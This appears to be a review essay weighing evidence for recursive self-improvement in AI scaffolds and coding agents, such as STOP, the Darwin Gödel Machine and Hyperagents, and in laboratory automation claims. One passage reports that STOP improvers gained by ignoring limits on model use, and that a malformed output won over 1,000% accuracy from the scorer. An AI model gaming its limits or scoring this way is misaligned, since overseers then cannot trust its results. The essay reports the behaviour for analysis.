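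The practice task was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A program sees strings of ten bits, each with a label that shows whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd or even. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4 as the model, the average score on unseen puzzles rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement.

The researchers then took an improver that had done well after four rounds and compared it with the seed improver on five new tasks. Both started from the same solution to each task.

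| Task | Starting solution | After the seed improver | After the later improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing grids of text | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Placing facilities cheaply | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying a logical formula | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network in two | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The seed improver raised the score by 18 points on average, and the later one by 39, so the scaffold had become a better improver, at least of programs for these five tasks. The result covers only one later improver, which the researchers chose because it had performed well on the practice puzzle. It also doesn't show that the scaffold had become better at improving improvers, since, as Zelikman and colleagues point out, an improver can get better at other tasks without getting better at optimizing itself.

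The outcome depended on the model. With GPT-3.5, average performance fell and only 3 of 25 runs produced a gain of at least 3%, even though its seed improver started with a higher score than GPT-4's (65% against 61%). Performance also fell with Mixtral, an open model, though more gradually.

One of GPT-3.5's mistakes shows why. It sometimes proposed an improver that randomly changed text in a program, with a small probability for each line. If each line has a 1% chance of damage, a 10-line solution stays intact about 90% of the time, but a 100-line improver stays intact only about 37% of the time. A method that did little harm to the practice solutions could therefore ruin the improver itself.

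Some of STOP's improvements were false. When the researchers did not strictly enforce limits on model use, improvers that ignored the limits did better, so the loop favoured them. In another case, a program returned its predictions in an unexpected arrangement, and the scoring function gave it an accuracy of more than 1,000%.

Zelikman and colleagues say that STOP is "not full recursive self-improvement", because the language model never changes. But the scaffold improved its own ability to improve other code, which is recursive self-improvement if only the scaffold counts as the system.

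Chen and colleagues audited the evidence behind claims of recursive self-improvement and found only four studies (15%) that compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with equal budgets. One of the four appears to be STOP, and they class its result as mixed, which fits the differences between models. They also report that in one comparison, an updated improver added 7.2 points and the original 4.9. Seven more studies compared a changing improver with a frozen one over a whole run, which is weaker evidence that the later improver is better.

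### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied self-modification to a complete coding agent. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine accepts a change only if it can prove that the change is useful, whereas the Darwin version tests its changes. It starts with one agent that can run commands and edit files, then repeats four steps:

1. Choose an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
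2. Use the logs of that agent's test results to propose a new feature.
3. Have the agent write the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on coding tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive lets the process return to agents that looked unpromising. In one run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, but later versions in that lineage surpassed all their ancestors.

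After 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks in existing software projects, had risen from 20% to 50%, and its score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had acquired a more precise editing tool and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best. The changes also helped when the researchers switched the agents to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that had played no part in the process. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the best later one solved 59.5%.

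These are lasting gains on a stated measure, so they are good evidence of self-improvement. Some of the gains may come from extra spending, though, since several attempts at a task usually cost more than one.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the improver mattered by running a second version in which the original agent made every modification. The agents in this version improved in the early rounds, but the paper reports that the gains "taper off quickly". Letting the improver change therefore helped over the whole run. According to Luo and colleagues, a result of this kind shows that revising the improver contributed to later improvement, but not which acquired knowledge was responsible. Runs with a frozen improver also don't show whether the final agent is a better improver than the original. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, so repeated comparisons from the same starting code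 would be slow and expensive.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at modifying itself, because self-modification is a coding task. This is plausible for carrying out a change but less so for choosing one. A SWE-bench task specifies what to fix, whereas improving an agent requires working out what to build. *Hyperagents* points out that in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, handwritten procedure generated the instructions for each change. The agents could not improve that procedure, however good they became at writing code.

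### Do better agents have better descendants?

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested the assumption that a high coding score is a sign of a good self-improver. They examined family trees of agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar program, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), and calculated how well an agent's own score predicted the best score that any of its descendants reached.

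They also tried a different predictor, which pools the test results of an agent and its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its two children pass 4 of 10 each, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its children pass 6 and 8. A's family has passed 14 of 30 tests and B's has passed 18, so a search guided by pooled results would favour B, even though A has the better individual score. They left out the branch that contained the best descendant when they tested this predictor, to keep the comparison fair.

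The table gives the correlations, weighted by the number of tests behind each prediction. A correlation of 1 would mean that the results rose in a straight line with the predictions, and 0 would mean that the two had no linear relationship.

| Predictor of the best descendant's score | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score, Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Agent's own score, SICA | 0.444 | 0.274 |
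| Pooled family results, Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.626 |

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent's own SWE-bench score accounted for only about 8% of the variation in its best descendant's score. Pooled results accounted for about 61%. These percentages are squared correlations that give more weight to agents with more tests. Unweighted, the correlations on SWE-bench were 0.406 for the agent's own score and 0.512 for pooled results, so much of the advantage of pooling there depends on the weighting.

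The low correlations make a rising coding score poor evidence that the improver has improved, but they don't prove that coding skill is unimportant for self-improvement. Both older programs give low-scoring agents fewer chances to reproduce, and leaving weak agents out of a comparison tends to reduce a correlation. An agent with many descendants is also more likely to have a high scorer among them. Later agents do most of the modifying, so the best score in a family doesn't measure its founder alone.

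In a partial replication, Wang and colleagues also reran the older programs with newer language models: GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini for SWE-bench, and two Qwen3-Coder models for Polyglot. All three programs started from an agent that solved 24 of 60 SWE-bench tasks. SICA's best agent solved 30, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 32 and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 34. On Polyglot, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised the score from 20.3% to 27.1%. Its gains were smaller than in the original experiment, but the starting agent was stronger and the models were different.

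The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved only two more SWE-bench tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine, which could easily be luck. The difference in computing time was clearer. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours, compared with 1,231, partly because it could create and test agents in parallel. In a larger run on all 500 tasks, it raised the number solved from 266 to 307. These results confirm that such agents can improve themselves, but they don't establish recursive self-improvement because they don't compare an early and a late improver from the same start.

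### Moving an improver to a new task

*Hyperagents* includes that comparison. A hyperagent combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The program can therefore change its method for choosing what to improve, which was fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The researchers first let hyperagents improve at predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and at designing the rewards used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The median score on unseen papers reached 0.71 when the meta agent could change and stayed at 0 when it was frozen. On the robot task, the scores were 0.372 and 0.213, respectively. The hyperagents did no better, statistically, than a Darwin Gödel Machine that people had customized for each job, but they didn't need the customization.

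The researchers then gave the hyperagents a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agents so that these would not change during the test, and allowed 50 iterations to produce a better task agent. They also transferred the two halves of each hyperagent separately, to see which half accounted for any advantage. The table shows the median gain over five runs, on a scale where 1 means agreeing with the expert graders every time.

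| | Original task agent | Task agent from the earlier jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Original meta agent | 0 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent from the earlier jobs | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The column for the original task agent compares the meta agents as improvers, since only the meta agent differs. The later meta agent led to a gain of 0.62, and the original led to none. Transferring only the task agent brought little gain on average, but the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.56, so it may have helped considerably in some runs.

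The later meta agents had developed methods that were useful for more than one task. They recorded the scores of successive versions and kept notes on what had worked, what had gone too far and what to try next. Agents from the customized Darwin Gödel Machine did not transfer in the same way. Their median gain was 0 when the researchers moved them to mathematics grading.

The size of the gap between the meta agents is harder to interpret. The original task agent scored 0 because it didn't give its answers in the required format, not because the language model couldn't grade mathematics. The original meta agent usually failed to fix this within 50 iterations. If fixing the format alone raised the score to 0.50, the later meta agent would still be the better improver, but most of its advantage would come from that one repair and only 0.12 from better grading.

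In a longer experiment, the meta agents could continue to change for 200 iterations. Hyperagents from the earlier jobs reached 0.64 and new ones reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier experience seems to have saved time, but it didn't clearly lead to a better grader.

A task agent that already answered in the right format would be a better test. The researchers came close to this by combining a meta agent from the earlier jobs with a human-designed grader. After 200 iterations, accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. Starting an original meta agent from the same grader would show how much of this gain came from having a better meta agent.

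The results support recursive self-improvement for one new task, with a frozen language model and rules written by people for scoring agents and choosing parent agents. They don't support explosive self-improvement, and the researchers write that they have not yet established "unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

### A research agent and its human-built improver

Srikanth and colleagues built AIDE², a system that rewrites an AI research agent. In an eight-day run, it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by a research agent that people had developed over two years.

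The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence by itself. A run of 99 useless changes would produce about four acceptances by chance. AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in this run, and two and four in two further runs, an average of 4.3.

Four benchmarks not used in the selection provide better evidence. The final agent beat the starting agent on all four, and matched or beat the human-built one. On one benchmark, the agents had to improve the core of a weather-forecasting program, although none of the selection tasks involved weather or physics. An agent from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks, so progress was not steady.

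Each research agent received the same starting code and budget on a given benchmark, so the final agent has become better at improving programs such as the weather model. But it didn't make these changes to itself. The human-built agent proposed every rewrite during the eight days, and that agent never changed. Srikanth and colleagues still call the process recursive because each round edits the latest accepted version, so the improvements accumulate.

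The researchers therefore also replaced the human-built agent with a discovered one. The new agent found rewrites that the system accepted, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it was better at this than the human-built agent. AIDE² provides evidence of lasting improvement in a research agent and of a greater capacity to improve other software, but it doesn't show whether that capacity extends to improving research agents.

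### What the laboratories report

AI companies work on a much larger scale, with people and models sharing the work. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside companies. In one benchmark, CORE-Bench, models try to reproduce published research from the original code and data. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. This shows that models can repeat other people's research, but not whether a company finishes its next model sooner.

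AI laboratories track how much of their own work AI does. Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges, and in September 2026 it reported the share of its AI research that Claude "leads". The companies produce these figures themselves, and outsiders can't easily check them. The figures support a claim about automation, but they don't by themselves establish self-improvement, because they measure how much of the work a model does and not how well anything performs.

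OpenAI makes a similar claim when it describes an AI system as a "research intern". An intern may do useful research, but other people usually decide what the research is for. If the system helps to produce better models, the company as a whole is improving its AI, which Yampolskiy might call indirect recursive self-improvement. We can't tell from the label whether each new model is better than the last at producing a successor.

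The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report that accompanies the model, uses a standard based on results. AI must have caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, and Anthropic found that it had not. To meet this standard, a company would have to make a year's worth of progress in six months, keep up that pace, and show that AI was responsible, because twice as many researchers or computers might have the same effect.

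Recursive self-improvement could be happening even if the company falls short of a doubling. For example, AI might make progress 40% faster, with each model helping to build a better one. Meeting that standard wouldn't show explosive growth, in the sense of a rising growth rate, because the pace could double once and then stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain a rising growth rate.

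Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that recursive self-improvement is starting. Anthropic's own figures support him if the term is used broadly, to cover any feedback from a model's abilities to the development of better models. They don't show that later models can produce better successors than earlier models could, given the same starting point. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described three possible futures: progress stalls, AI makes research much more efficient while people choose its direction, or AI achieves full recursive self-improvement. The company places itself on the second path.

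### Why the share of work can mislead

AI can do a large share of the work by doing the easy part. A compiler writes all the machine code in an ordinary program, but people still design the program. Conversely, a model that did 1% of the research might contribute the idea that halves the cost of training.

AI's share of the work can also rise without any benefit. Suppose researchers work 100 hours a week, and the company adds 300 hours of automated experiments that nobody had considered worth running. AI now does 75% of the work, but if the experiments find nothing useful, the next model will be no better.

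The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. Suppose a project takes people 100 days: 40 for writing code, 20 for reviewing it and 40 for planning and running experiments. If AI writes 80% of the code in almost no time, the project takes 68 days, which is about 1.5 times as fast. If the additional code also doubles the review time, the project takes 88 days and is only 1.14 times as fast, even though AI still writes 80% of the code.

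*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* includes such losses in its mathematical model. Companies have to generate, evaluate, train and deploy a new system before its abilities can help with further research, and they may lose part of the potential gain in the process. For example, a new system might let researchers prepare 20% more experiments, but if half of the extra ones have to wait for computers, the company runs only 10% more. The mathematical model also includes a delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting increase in research productivity, so a company's share of automated work could rise months before its research speeds up.

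A laboratory that keeps its old models could measure improvement capacity more directly by running the improver comparison on last year's model and this year's. Each could spend a month producing a small new model, starting from the same training code. Researchers would have to give both the same amount of help, preferably without knowing which model they were working with.
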